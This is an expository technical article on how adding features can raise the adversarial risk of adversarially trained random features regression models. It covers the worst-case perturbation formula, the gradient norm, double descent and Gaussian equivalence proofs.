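# How extra parameters can worsen adversarial robustness in random features models

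## Random features, adversarial training and the high-dimensional limit

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a trained model to stay accurate when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause an error. The problem became well known through image classifiers, whose predicted label can change when pixels are altered too slightly for a person to see. A common defence, adversarial training, fits the model to altered inputs instead of the originals. Adversarially trained networks still do considerably worse on altered inputs than on clean ones. One possible reason is that they usually have more parameters than training examples. This overparameterization often helps on clean inputs, but its effect on robustness is much less clear.

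Random features models are two-layer neural networks with a random first layer that stays fixed, so the number of trained parameters can vary while the rest of the problem stays the same. They are also simple enough to analyze exactly. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived the models' error on worst-case altered inputs in a high-dimensional limit. They found that this error can rise with the number of features, even where error on clean inputs falls. The paper was published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2024.

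### The model and the data

A random features model takes an input x with d coordinates, computes N numbers from it (the features), and predicts with a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = Σ θ_ℓ σ(w_ℓ·x), with ℓ running from 1 to N.

Each w_ℓ is a vector drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere before training, independently of the data. These vectors are the rows of the first-layer matrix W. The nonlinearity σ is also fixed, so training adjusts only the N second-layer weights, θ. Rahimi and Recht introduced this construction to approximate kernel methods with less computation. Kernel methods predict by measuring how similar a new input is to the training inputs, which takes a lot of computation on large datasets.

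Hassani and Javanmard use a shifted ReLU nonlinearity, σ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π). The subtracted constant gives every feature mean zero, which suits labels that also have mean zero.

A random features model only partly resembles a real network. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that some very wide networks barely move their weights during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weight changes, with features fixed by the random initial weights. Most networks of practical interest also learn their features, which a random features model does not do.

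The data follow a linear rule with noise:

y = β·x + ξ.

The d coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians, β is an unknown vector of length 1, and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance τ². The signal β·x therefore has variance 1, and a predictor that always outputs zero has expected squared error 1 + τ², which is a useful baseline.

Assuming a linear target is less restrictive than it may seem, even though the model is nonlinear. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, also studied targets with a random nonlinear part. They proved that when N and n (the number of training examples) are both proportional to d, the model learns only the linear part, and the nonlinear part behaves like additional noise. Their result is for training without an adversary.

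### Two risks and one training rule

The standard risk is the expected squared error on a fresh, unaltered test point:

M² = E[(y − f(x))²].

For the adversarial risk, an adversary may first add to the test input any vector δ of Euclidean length at most ε:

AR = E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − f(x + δ))²].

The adversary chooses the perturbation δ after training, knowing the model and the test point, including its label. It can choose a different δ for each point. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, the adversarial risk is at least as large as the standard risk.

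Adversarial training minimizes the same worst-case error averaged over the training set:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/2n) Σ max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of (y_i − f(x_i + δ_i))².

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out this min-max formulation for deep networks. An inner maximization finds the perturbation that most increases the loss, and an outer minimization finds the weights that minimize the resulting loss. The idea goes back to Wald's work in robust optimization. Hassani and Javanmard describe the formulation as implicit smoothing, because the model has to output the same y_i throughout a ball around x_i. With ε = 0, it reduces to ordinary least squares. Their analysis uses the same ε in training and at test time.

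The outer problem is convex for a random features model, unlike for a deep network, where finding the minimum is difficult and not guaranteed. The prediction is linear in θ, so the squared error at any given perturbation is convex in θ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Therefore, if a larger random features model turns out less robust, a bad local minimum cannot be the cause.

### Why the errors become deterministic

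The theory works in the proportional limit, where N, n and d all go to infinity while N/d and n/d stay fixed. Classical statistics holds N and d fixed and lets n grow, but then overfitting disappears because the data eventually determine every parameter. In the proportional limit, the number of examples per parameter stays constant as all three grow, so one can still set the overparameterization ratio N/n to different values.

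The risk of a trained model is random because it depends on the randomly drawn training examples and directions w_ℓ. In high dimension the risk fluctuates little, because it depends on many independent draws and no single draw matters much. The squared length of a Gaussian input is a simple example. It is a sum of d independent terms with mean 1, so it equals d up to a relative error of about √(2/d), which is 14% for d = 100 and 1.4% for d = 10,000.

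Proving the same for the solution of a min-max problem is much harder. Hassani and Javanmard show that the adversarial risk of the trained model converges in probability to a fixed number, found by solving an optimization problem in five scalar unknowns. In their simulations, average results from gradient descent are already close to the theoretical curves at d = 100 and n = 300. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, proves a similar result for the whole course of training. It covers linear models and other models that depend on the input through a single projection, trained by stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step. As d grows, their adversarial risk over time converges to a deterministic curve.

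"Infinite width" here means taking the proportional limit first and then letting N/d grow. N therefore exceeds any fixed multiple of d, but the result does not cover N of order d², where random features can begin to capture nonlinear parts of a target.

### Double descent without an adversary

Once N reaches n, a random features model can generally interpolate the training data, meaning that it fits every label exactly, noise included. Beyond that threshold, infinitely many choices of θ interpolate, and the training algorithm determines which one is found. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, finds the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest Euclidean length. Hastie and colleagues explain that every gradient step is a linear combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so θ stays in their span, and the only interpolator in that span is the minimum-norm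 one.

According to textbook statistics, fitting noise this way should make test error high. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) describes a different pattern called double descent, in which test error follows a U-shape up to the interpolation threshold, peaks there, and then falls again as the model grows.

Mei and Montanari derived this curve exactly for random features regression. Without regularization, test error diverges at N = n. They split the test error into bias (the error that remains after averaging predictions over the label noise) and variance (the error from the noise). Both diverge at the threshold and strictly decrease beyond it. In the cases they plot, the test error is often lowest at infinite width.

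Mei and Montanari's formula gives the following values for ReLU features with three examples per input dimension (n/d = 3) and noise variance τ² = 0.5. They measure error against the noiseless target, so the last column adds τ² to obtain the standard risk.

| N/n | Error against noiseless target | Standard risk M² |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 1 | diverges | diverges |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
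| 10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| ∞ | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Always predicting zero would score 1.5 in the last column, and a perfect predictor 0.5. A model with one third as many features as examples is hardly better than the zero predictor, while a very wide one that interpolates all the noise gets most of the way to the optimum. (Mei and Montanari place their inputs on a sphere of radius √d instead of drawing them from a Gaussian. In the limit this makes no difference, and Hassani and Javanmard recover the same curve as ε goes to zero.)

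Near N = n, essentially only one choice of weights fits the labels, and those weights are enormous. Adding features lowers the variance because more choices then fit the labels, and the minimum-norm solution can spread the fit over more weights and keep their overall norm small. Mei and Montanari add that the nonlinear part of the features acts roughly like a ridge penalty, a term in the loss that discourages large weights, even when the loss has no such term. With an explicit ridge penalty of the best strength, the peak disappears and test error falls steadily with N.

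That last finding makes it harder to guess whether extra features hurt adversarial robustness. Adversarial training also restrains the model. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) describe its similarities to ridge regression and to the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. If adversarial training worked just like a well-chosen ridge penalty, we would expect extra features to be safe.

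### Why linear models cannot settle it

The first exact results on adversarial training were for linear regression, which is easier to analyse. But a linear model has one parameter for each of its d input coordinates, so adding parameters requires changing the inputs.

For Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates and a target β of length 1, Hastie and colleagues show that the limiting error against the noiseless target is τ²·γ/(1 − γ) when γ = d/n is below 1, and (1 − 1/γ) + τ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1. The error peaks at γ = 1 and then descends, but its global minimum is always on the underparameterized side because of the term 1 − 1/γ. This term arises because the interpolator can recover only the part of β that lies in the span of the n training inputs, and that part shrinks as d grows. A large linear model therefore already does badly on clean inputs of this kind, so we learn little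 about overparameterization as such if it also does badly under attack.

Whether extra features make linear models less robust also depends on the set-up. Ribeiro and Schön give an example with d features that each carry a weak signal about the label. The best predictor has standard risk 1/d, but its adversarial risk grows in proportion to d when an adversary can shift every coordinate by a small fixed amount. In another of their examples, larger models become more vulnerable to that adversary but less vulnerable to one whose total shift is bounded in Euclidean norm. They conclude that extra features can make a model more robust or more brittle.

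Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived exact limits of the standard and adversarial risks for adversarially trained linear regression with a Euclidean adversary. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, training against a small or moderate ε lowers the standard risk too. With ten examples per coordinate, this benefit almost disappears, and a larger ε raises the standard risk. The standard risk still shows double descent as a function of d/n. Its peak is near d/n = 1 for small ε and moves to higher ratios as ε grows. Its minimum is below the interpolation threshold.

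Hassani and Javanmard later cite this work as showing that adversarially trained linear models become less robust as they become more overparameterized. But the double-descent curves in the 2020 paper show standard risk, so they support that reading only indirectly. The paper proves that as n/d goes to infinity, adversarial training with a suitable ε reaches the best trade-off between standard and adversarial risk achievable by any estimator. Any worse trade-off at finite n/d therefore comes from estimating the model on limited data.

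*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that, in a linear model with more parameters than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial training problem if and only if the training radius is below a threshold. In a numerical example with n = 60 examples, the threshold rises with d/n, the ratio of parameters to examples. Adversarial training can therefore give a sufficiently overparameterized linear model the same solution as ordinary least squares, which fits the noise in the training data.

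### How large the attack is

In the random features analysis, the perturbation size ε stays constant as the input dimension d grows. A Gaussian input has length about √d, so the ratio of the perturbation's length to the input's is about ε/√d, which goes to zero. For ε = 1, this ratio is about a tenth at d = 100 and a hundredth at d = 10,000.

Such an attack can still do a lot of damage because the adversary can choose its direction. A perturbation of length ε in a random direction changes the signal β·x by roughly ε/√d, which is negligible, but one along β changes it by ε. Since the signal has standard deviation 1, an attack with ε = 1 can change it by as much as its typical size, even though the perturbation is tiny compared with the input.

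The true function f(x) = β·x has only the noise as its error on clean inputs, and the adversary can enlarge every such error by exactly ε, so the function's adversarial risk is τ² + 2√(2/π)·τε + ε². For τ² = 0.5, this is 0.62 at ε = 0.1 and 2.63 at ε = 1, compared with a standard risk of 0.5. The zero predictor has an adversarial risk of 1.5 at every ε, since no perturbation can change a constant output, so it does better than the true function at ε = 1.

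Comparisons with other results must account for how inputs are scaled. Many theorems, including those on how many parameters smooth interpolation requires, place inputs on a sphere of radius 1. Converting from the Gaussian scaling to this one divides input lengths by √d, so the attack radius becomes ε/√d and the model's gradient becomes √d times as long. Hassani and Javanmard note that on the unit sphere, perturbations much longer than 1/√d push the robust error of any model towards one. A constant ε in the Gaussian scaling is therefore about as strong as an attack can be while robustness remains possible. This limit applies mainly to classification. Javanmard and colleagues point out that in regression the squared loss varies smoothly with the prediction, and robustness does not break down in the same way.

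When N grows while n, d, the noise level and ε stay fixed, the standard risk without an adversary falls once N exceeds n. The worst-case training loss cannot rise, because a larger model can always give its extra features zero weight. Neither fact determines whether the adversarial risk, which is the worst-case error on new inputs, rises or falls.

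## Adversarial risk as a combination of error and gradient norm

Computing the adversarial risk directly requires finding the worst perturbation of every test point. Hassani and Javanmard show that for random features models in the proportional limit, this search has a simple solution, and the adversarial risk depends on the trained model only through two numbers. These are M, the square root of the standard risk, and the gradient norm s, the root-mean-square length of the gradient of f(x) with respect to x. The gradient points in the direction in which f(x) increases fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase per unit of distance.

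### Why the model is almost linear near a data point

If the nonlinearity σ were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the adversary would simply move the input along it. ReLU is linear except for a kink at zero. A hidden unit (one of the N features) with w_ℓ·x > 0 is active, meaning that its output changes as x moves. A unit with w_ℓ·x < 0 has a constant output. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum over the active units:

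∇f(x) = Σ θ_ℓ w_ℓ, over all ℓ with w_ℓ·x > 0.

A perturbation can change this sum only by pushing units across their kinks, and few units are close enough to cross. For a Gaussian input, w_ℓ·x is a standard normal variable, so its typical size is 1. A perturbation in a random direction changes it by only about ε/√d, the same as for the signal β·x. For ε = 1, about 3% of units therefore cross their kinks at d = 100, and about 0.3% at d = 10,000.

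The adversary chooses the direction of the perturbation δ, so Hassani and Javanmard need a bound that holds for every direction. They first show that, up to a logarithmic factor, at most about d^(2/3) units have w_ℓ·x within d^(−1/3) of zero, out of a total proportional to d. Any other unit can cross its kink only if the perturbation changes w_ℓ·x by more than d^(−1/3). The squared changes, summed over all units, cannot exceed a constant times ε², because the random directions w_ℓ are spread out and no single δ lines up with many of them. So at most about d^(2/3) of the remaining units can cross.

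If no single weight θ_ℓ is much larger than 1/√d, the combined effect of the units that cross on the output is at most of order log(d)/d^(1/6), which goes to zero as d grows. The bound holds for all permitted θ at once, so it also covers weights chosen by training.

This rate is very slow: log(d)/d^(1/6) is still about 1.4 at d = 1,000,000. The proof therefore gives little information about models of practical size. The close match between theory and simulation at d = 100 is better evidence for those models.

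*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves the same near-linearity for deep ReLU networks whose weights are all random, with constant depth and polynomially related layer widths. A ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly, but the paper bounds this change by a term that shrinks with width. Near-linearity also gives a way to reverse the sign of the output, by moving the input a distance of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient in whichever direction brings f(x) towards zero.

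*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step finds an adversarial perturbation in random two-layer and deeper fully connected networks. Another explanation of adversarial examples relies on isoperimetry, the fact that in high dimension almost every point lies close to any set of substantial size. The paper notes that this explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why they are easy to find.

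*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that in most random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower with depth, moving an input x along the gradient by about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. A Gaussian input has length about √d, so this distance stays roughly constant as d grows, which matches the scale of ε in the random features analysis. Hassani and Javanmard's result, by contrast, covers trained second-layer weights and gives the exact size of the damage.

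### The worst perturbation

Once the model is linear within the ball of radius ε, finding the worst perturbation takes one line. Write r = y − f(x) for the residual on the clean input and g for the gradient at x. After a perturbation δ, the residual is approximately r − g·δ. To make it as large as possible in absolute value, the adversary moves along the gradient in whichever direction takes the prediction further from the label:

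δ = −ε · sign(r) · g/‖g‖.

(Hassani and Javanmard's appendix prints this without the minus sign, which would make the residual smaller.) The worst-case residual is then

|y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖,

with an error that vanishes as d grows. The attack adds the same amount whether the clean prediction was good or bad, namely ε times the gradient length at that point.

### One gradient norm for almost all points

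The gradient length could in principle vary a lot between inputs, because different inputs activate different units. In high dimension it hardly varies at all. To see why, write the ReLU as max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2. The gradient then has two parts:

∇f(x) = ½ Σ θ_ℓ w_ℓ + ½ Σ θ_ℓ sign(w_ℓ·x) w_ℓ, with both sums over all N units.

The first part is the same at every input. The second changes direction from one input to the next, but its length stays nearly constant. Its squared length is ¼‖θ‖² plus many small terms, one for each pair of units, which largely cancel because their signs vary.

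Hassani and Javanmard show that, for a fixed θ, the squared gradient length at a random input differs from its mean by more than γ with probability at most a constant times log⁶(d)/(dγ²). This bound is not enough for training, because θ depends on the training inputs and could make the gradient unusually long or short at some of them. They therefore also prove that the share of training points at which the squared length differs from its mean by more than 1/log(d) goes to zero, for all permitted θ at once. These points are too few to affect the average loss.

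Adversarial training therefore simplifies too. In the limit, it minimizes

(1/2n) Σ (|y_i − f(x_i)| + εs)²,

where s depends on θ but not on i. The inner search over perturbations has disappeared, and Hassani and Javanmard show that the minimizer of this simpler loss converges to the minimizer of the original one.

### Conditions on the trained weights

These results require three conditions on θ, each with a constant C that does not depend on d:

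- The norm ‖θ‖ is at most C.
- Every individual weight is at most C√(log(d)/d) in absolute value.
- The sum of the weights is at most C√(d/log(d)) in absolute value.

The condition on individual weights rules out models that depend on only a few units. If one weight equals 1 and the rest are zero, the gradient has length 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, so no single number describes its length. The condition on the sum rules out models such as the one in which every weight equals 1/√N. That model meets the first two conditions, but the nonlinear parts of its units add up to a function of the input's length, which contributes an extra term to s².

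Hassani and Javanmard ensure that the trained weights meet these conditions by adding a small penalty of strength ζ to the training loss. The penalty is on the squared norm of θ and, more weakly, on the squared sum of the weights. They let ζ go to zero only after d has gone to infinity.

Comparing the trained model with θ = 0 bounds the norm. The trained model's penalized loss cannot exceed the loss at θ = 0, which is half the average squared label, so ‖θ‖² is at most about (1 + τ²)/ζ. The penalty on the sum bounds the third quantity in the same way.

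The size of an individual weight can be estimated by fitting the model without that weight's unit and then adding the unit back. The unit's direction w_ℓ is random and independent of the rest of the fit, so its feature correlates with the residuals only by chance. Both this correlation and the weight the unit receives are of order √(log(d)/d).

The bound on ‖θ‖ loosens as ζ shrinks, so the result for unpenalized adversarial training depends on taking the two limits in this order.

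### What the gradient norm consists of

The mean squared gradient length is a sum over pairs of units. A pair contributes θ_ℓ θ_k (w_ℓ·w_k) whenever both units are active. Two units with inner product ρ = w_ℓ·w_k are both active with probability (π − arccos ρ)/(2π), which is 1/4 for orthogonal directions and 1/2 for identical ones. Hassani and Javanmard collect these terms in a matrix J, defined so that s = ‖Jθ‖. The entry of J² for units ℓ and k is

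(J²)_ℓk = ρ(π − arccos ρ)/(2π).

A short calculation from this formula, made independently of their proof, gives a simpler expression for s². Random directions in high dimension are almost orthogonal, so ρ is of order 1/√d for two different units. For small ρ, the entry is approximately ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π), while on the diagonal, where ρ = 1, it is exactly 1/2. Adding up all the entries gives

s² ≈ ¼‖Wᵀθ‖² + ¼‖θ‖².

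The ρ² terms add up to about (Σθ_ℓ)²/(2πd), which the condition on the sum of the weights sends to zero.

The two terms match the two parts of the gradient. The z/2 parts of the units sum to the linear function b·x, with b = ½Wᵀθ, whose gradient has squared length ¼‖Wᵀθ‖². The |z|/2 parts sum to the model's nonlinear component, which contributes ¼‖θ‖². Since the target is linear, only the linear component can help predict it.

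The standard risk has a similar decomposition:

M² = τ² + ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖² + (¼ − 1/(2π))‖θ‖².

The first term is the label noise, the second is the error of the linear component, and the third is the variance of the nonlinear component, which acts as additional noise. The coefficient of ‖θ‖² is about 0.09 in the standard risk and 0.25 in s², so large weights add more to the squared gradient than to the standard risk. A linear function of a standard Gaussian input has variance equal to its squared gradient length. For the same variance, the nonlinear component has a squared gradient about 2.75 times as large, because |z| has slope 1 or −1 but varies less than z.

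### The formula for the adversarial risk

With a single gradient norm s for almost all points, the adversarial risk is the mean of (|r| + εs)². Expanding the square gives

AR = E[r²] + 2εs·E|r| + ε²s².

The first term is M². The second requires the mean absolute residual, which depends on the distribution of r. If r is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation M, then E|r| = √(2/π)·M, or about 0.80M. The result is

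AR = M² + 2√(2/π)·εMs + ε²s².

Hassani and Javanmard's main text prints the last term as ε²θᵀJθ, but their derivation gives ε²‖Jθ‖², which is ε²s².

The noise ξ and the signal β·x are exactly Gaussian. The model's output, a sum of nonlinear functions, is Gaussian only in the limit, which the authors justify by replacing the features with Gaussian ones. For any distribution of r, E|r| lies between 0 and M, so the adversarial risk lies between M² + ε²s² and (M + εs)².

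The formula reproduces the adversarial risk of the true function β·x when M = τ and s = 1. When s = 0, it reproduces the adversarial risk of the zero predictor, and this risk does not depend on ε.

For a weak attack, the middle term matters most because it is proportional to ε, while the last term is proportional to ε². It contains the product of M and s because an extra error increases the squared error more when the prediction is already wrong. Label noise keeps M from falling below τ, even for a perfect predictor, so it makes every model with a nonzero gradient more vulnerable to weak attacks.

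### Two models whose ranking depends on the attack

Suppose that model A has a standard risk of 1 and a gradient norm of 0.5. Model B has a higher standard risk, 1.2, but a gradient norm of only 0.2. The formula gives these adversarial risks:

| ε | Model A (M² = 1, s = 0.5) | Model B (M² = 1.2, s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.59 |

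Model A has lower adversarial risk than model B for attacks weaker than ε ≈ 0.38, and higher risk for stronger ones. At ε = 1, the attack adds 1.05 to A's risk but only 0.39 to B's. A change that lowers a model's standard risk can therefore raise its adversarial risk if it also increases the gradient norm. Adding features is one such change, and its effect on robustness depends on how it changes both M and s.

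### The best achievable trade-off

Some combinations of M and s are impossible. A model with a small gradient cannot fit the signal closely, so reducing s eventually raises M. The formulas above give the limits of this trade-off.

The nonlinear component increases both M and s, so no random features model can have a lower adversarial risk than its own linear component b·x. Among linear functions with a given gradient length, the one whose gradient points in the direction of β has the lowest adversarial risk. The best possible predictor of this kind is therefore cβ·x for some slope c between 0 and 1, which has s = c and M² = τ² + (1 − c)².

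For τ² = 0.5, the best slope is about 0.94 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, it is about 0.64, with an adversarial risk of 1.14, compared with 1.31 for the true function and 1.5 for the zero predictor. As ε increases, it pays to follow the signal less and less. The best slope reaches zero at

ε = √(π/2)/√(1 + τ²),

which is about 1.02 for this noise level. Beyond that point, no random features model of any size can do better than always predicting zero, even with unlimited training data. A high adversarial risk at ε = 1 or above is thus partly due to the strength of the attack and would not by itself show that a model has too many parameters. Evidence against overparameterization has to come from how the risk changes with N at a fixed ε.

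### Where the approximation ends

The linear approximation requires perturbations to be short compared with the input. A perturbation of length comparable to √d changes w_ℓ·x by an amount of order 1 in a typical unit, so a substantial share of the units cross their kinks. For a random perturbation as long as the input, the share is about a quarter. The gradient at x then no longer describes the model's behavior at x + δ, and the closed form for the worst perturbation fails.

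The first-layer weights must also be random. Training them can align many of the vectors w_ℓ with a few useful directions. A perturbation along one of these directions then changes w_ℓ·x by a constant amount in many units, whereas it would change a random unit by only about ε/√d. In the extreme case, every unit has the same w, and the whole model switches on or off at a single kink. Its gradient has a fixed length on half of the inputs and is zero on the rest, so M and s no longer determine the adversarial risk.

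## Gaussian equivalence under adversarial training

The adversarial risk depends on the trained model only through M and s. Both depend on θ̂, the minimizer of the adversarial training loss, and θ̂ has no closed form. The theorems that describe such minimizers in high dimension require Gaussian data, and random features are not Gaussian. For instance, a shifted ReLU feature takes the same value, −1/√(2π), on half of all inputs.

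Hassani and Javanmard therefore replace the features with Gaussian ones whose means and covariances match in the limit, and argue that the limiting adversarial risk stays the same, a property called Gaussian equivalence. Several groups had relied on it as a conjecture before *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) proved it for a broad class of training problems without an adversary.

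### Splitting the activation function

The replacement starts by splitting the activation function σ into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

σ(z) = μ0 + μ1z + μ2σ⊥(z).

For a standard Gaussian variable G, the coefficients are

- μ0 = E[σ(G)],
- μ1 = E[Gσ(G)],
- μ2² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1².

The variable σ⊥(G) has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with G. For the shifted ReLU, μ0 = 0, μ1 = 1/2 and μ2² = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. Each feature therefore has variance 0.341, with 73% from the linear term and 27% from the σ⊥ term.

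For the shifted ReLU, the remainder μ2σ⊥(z) is |z|/2 − 1/√(2π), which is mostly quadratic. The best-fitting multiple of z² − 1 accounts for about 88% of its variance (1/(4π) ≈ 0.080 out of 0.091).

### The noisy linear model

The Gaussian replacement keeps the linear part of each feature and puts random noise in place of the remainder:

f = μ1Wx + μ2u,

where u is a vector of N independent standard Gaussians, drawn independently of x. (An activation with a nonzero mean would add the constant μ0 to every feature.) The label is still y = β·x + ξ. Given W, these features are Gaussian, and they are a linear function of the input plus noise, hence the name noisy linear model.

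The remainder σ⊥(w_ℓ·x) can be treated as noise, even though x determines it completely, because it is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, including the target. To see this, take any direction v and split v·x into a multiple of w_ℓ·x and a part independent of w_ℓ·x. The remainder is uncorrelated with the first part by construction and independent of the second.

The remainders of different units are also almost uncorrelated. For two units whose directions have a small inner product ρ, the correlation is about 0.88ρ². A typical ρ is 1/√d, so at d = 100 the correlation is about 0.1 between the linear parts of two features and about 0.01 between their remainders.

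Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, but the model uses the features only through weighted sums. A weighted sum of many weakly dependent terms is nearly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables are independent if they are uncorrelated. The combined remainder therefore behaves like noise independent of β·x.

The remainder is not really noise, but the model would have to learn quadratic functions of x to exploit this. There are d(d + 1)/2 quadratic monomials, or 5,050 at d = 100, which is too many to learn with a few hundred features and examples.

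The small correlations between remainders can still add up, because they are all positive. The variance of the combined remainder is about

μ2²‖θ‖² + (Σθ_ℓ)²/(4πd),

and the noisy linear model contains only the first term. The condition on the sum of the weights, which was also needed for the gradient norm, makes the second term vanish. An odd activation function has no quadratic part, so this problem does not arise.

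### Why the gradient must come from the true model

The noisy linear model has the wrong gradient because its noise u does not change with x. Its gradient is only ½Wᵀθ, so the squared gradient norm is missing the term ¼‖θ‖².

Replacing the random features model with the noisy linear model can make a fragile model look perfectly robust. When N > d, some unit weight vectors θ satisfy Wᵀθ = 0. For these weights, the noisy linear model outputs pure noise, which no perturbation of x can change. The random features model with the same weights has a gradient norm of 1/2, so an attack with ε = 1 can change its output by 0.5, more than the output's standard deviation of 0.30.

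Hassani and Javanmard avoid this error by simplifying the attack before they replace the features. They keep the term ε‖Jθ‖, which equals εs, from the ReLU model and replace only the features in the residual. This gives the training loss

(1/2n) Σ (|y_i − θ·f_i| + ε‖Jθ‖)²,

plus the small penalty on the weights.

Robustness therefore depends on a property of the activation function that does not affect the standard risk. For a smooth activation function, the calculation that gave s² for ReLU gives

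s² ≈ μ1²‖Wᵀθ‖² + (E[σ′(G)²] − μ1²)‖θ‖².

Two activation functions with the same μ0, μ1 and μ2 give the same limiting standard risk after ordinary training. But the model whose activation function has the larger mean squared slope E[σ′(G)²] has a larger gradient norm and is easier to attack.

### Equivalence for fixed weights

Equivalence is easiest to prove when θ does not depend on the input x. Goldt and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for this case, and Hu and Lu describe the theorem as an important step towards the full result. For a fixed θ without unusually large entries, the pair (θ·σ(Wx), β·x) has approximately the same joint distribution as (θ·f, β·x), which is Gaussian. The theorem has to cover the joint distribution because the residual contains both the model's output and the signal.

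The standard central limit theorem applies to sums of independent terms. Here all N terms depend on the same x, but they depend only weakly on each other because random directions are nearly orthogonal.

Hu and Lu give their own proof, using Stein's method. For a standard Gaussian variable G, E[ψ′(G) − Gψ(G)] = 0 for every well-behaved function ψ. They bound how far the model's output, scaled to variance 1, can deviate from this identity. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is at most on the order of the largest weight. If one weight were much larger than the rest, the output would have roughly the skewed distribution of a single feature.

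For the adversarial risk, the first two moments of the absolute residual must also converge. Convergence in distribution does not guarantee this, because rare but very large residuals could still affect the moments. Hassani and Javanmard rule out this effect by showing that the third moment stays bounded. For any fixed θ that meets their conditions on the weights, the two models have the same limiting adversarial risk.

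### Why training complicates the argument

The trained weights θ̂ depend on the training inputs, so the central limit theorem does not apply to the model's outputs on those inputs. In Hu and Lu's simulation with a tanh activation, logistic loss, d = 600, N = 900 and n = 1,800, these outputs are clearly not Gaussian, and they are further from Gaussian when the ridge penalty is weaker.

A new test input is independent of θ̂, so the theorem applies at test time. The difficulty is in training, where nonlinear features give one weight vector, θ̂, and noisy linear features give another. The two vectors do not have to be close, but they must have the same M and s in the limit.

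### Replacing one example at a time

Hu and Lu first compare the minimum values of the two training losses. They use a technique that Lindeberg introduced in 1922 to prove the central limit theorem. They start with nonlinear features for all n examples and switch one example at a time to noisy linear features, keeping its input and label.

After n switches, the problem is the noisy linear one. The total change is negligible if each switch changes the minimum average loss by much less than 1/n in expectation. The bound for a single switch is about N^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. Since n is proportional to N, the total change is at most about N^(−1/2), up to the same factors.

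The proof bounds the effect of switching example k by comparing both versions of the problem with a third one that leaves this example out. The minimizer of this leave-one-out problem, θ₋ₖ, is independent of x_k, so the central limit theorem applies to its prediction for example k with either kind of features.

They then add the example back and calculate how much the minimum loss rises. Close to its minimum, the leave-one-out loss is approximately quadratic. With this approximation, the rise is

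min over z of [ℓ(z; y) + (z − z₀)²/(2γ)].

Here z₀ is the prediction of θ₋ₖ for example k, and z is the prediction after the example is added back. The first term is the loss on example k. The second is the penalty for changing the prediction from z₀ to z, since this change worsens the fit to the other examples. γ measures how easily the prediction can change. Both γ and the joint distribution of z₀ and the label are nearly the same for the two kinds of features, so the expected rise is too.

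For the squared loss ½(z − y)², the new prediction is (z₀ + γy)/(1 + γ), a weighted average of the old prediction z₀ and the label y. This suggests why predictions on training examples are not Gaussian in classification. The old prediction is roughly Gaussian, but fitting the example moves it towards a label that is either 1 or −1. A weaker ridge penalty makes γ larger, which gives the label more weight.

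The proof also needs a bound on the individual weights of every leave-one-out minimizer, because the error in the central limit theorem depends on the largest weight. Hu and Lu call this a nontrivial challenge. Hassani and Javanmard bound these weights the same way they bound those of the fully trained model.

### From training losses to norms

Two problems can have the same minimum training loss but different test errors, so the proofs compare test errors by adding small penalties to the training loss and tracking how the minimum changes.

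Let Φ(λ) be the minimum of the training loss plus λ‖θ‖², and let θ̂ be the minimizer at λ. If the penalty strength rises to λ + t, θ̂ may no longer be optimal, but it still gives an upper bound on the new minimum, so Φ(λ + t) ≤ Φ(λ) + t‖θ̂‖². The same reasoning works for λ − t. Together, the two bounds give

[Φ(λ + t) − Φ(λ)]/t ≤ ‖θ̂‖² ≤ [Φ(λ) − Φ(λ − t)]/t.

For example, a single weight θ with loss (θ − 1)² + λθ² has minimum loss Φ(λ) = λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 with t = 0.1, the bounds on the minimizer's squared norm are 0.238 and 0.263. The minimizer is θ̂ = 1/2, so its squared norm of 0.25 lies between them.

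If the nonlinear and noisy linear problems have the same limiting Φ for all λ in a small interval, and this limit is differentiable at the λ of interest, then the squared norms of both minimizers converge to its derivative there.

Changing the penalty gives other quantities. Hu and Lu use one penalty for the variance of the model's output and another for its correlation with the signal. Hassani and Javanmard use the squared norm ‖θ‖², the squared error of the linear component ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖², and the squared sum of the weights. The second of these contains the unknown vector β, so it can't be used in actual training, but it is valid in a proof.

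With these three penalties, they prove that the minimum loss of the nonlinear problem converges to a constant if and only if the noisy linear problem's does, and to the same constant. They then conclude that both trained weight vectors meet the conditions on the weights with probability tending to 1, and that the difference between their values of M goes to zero.

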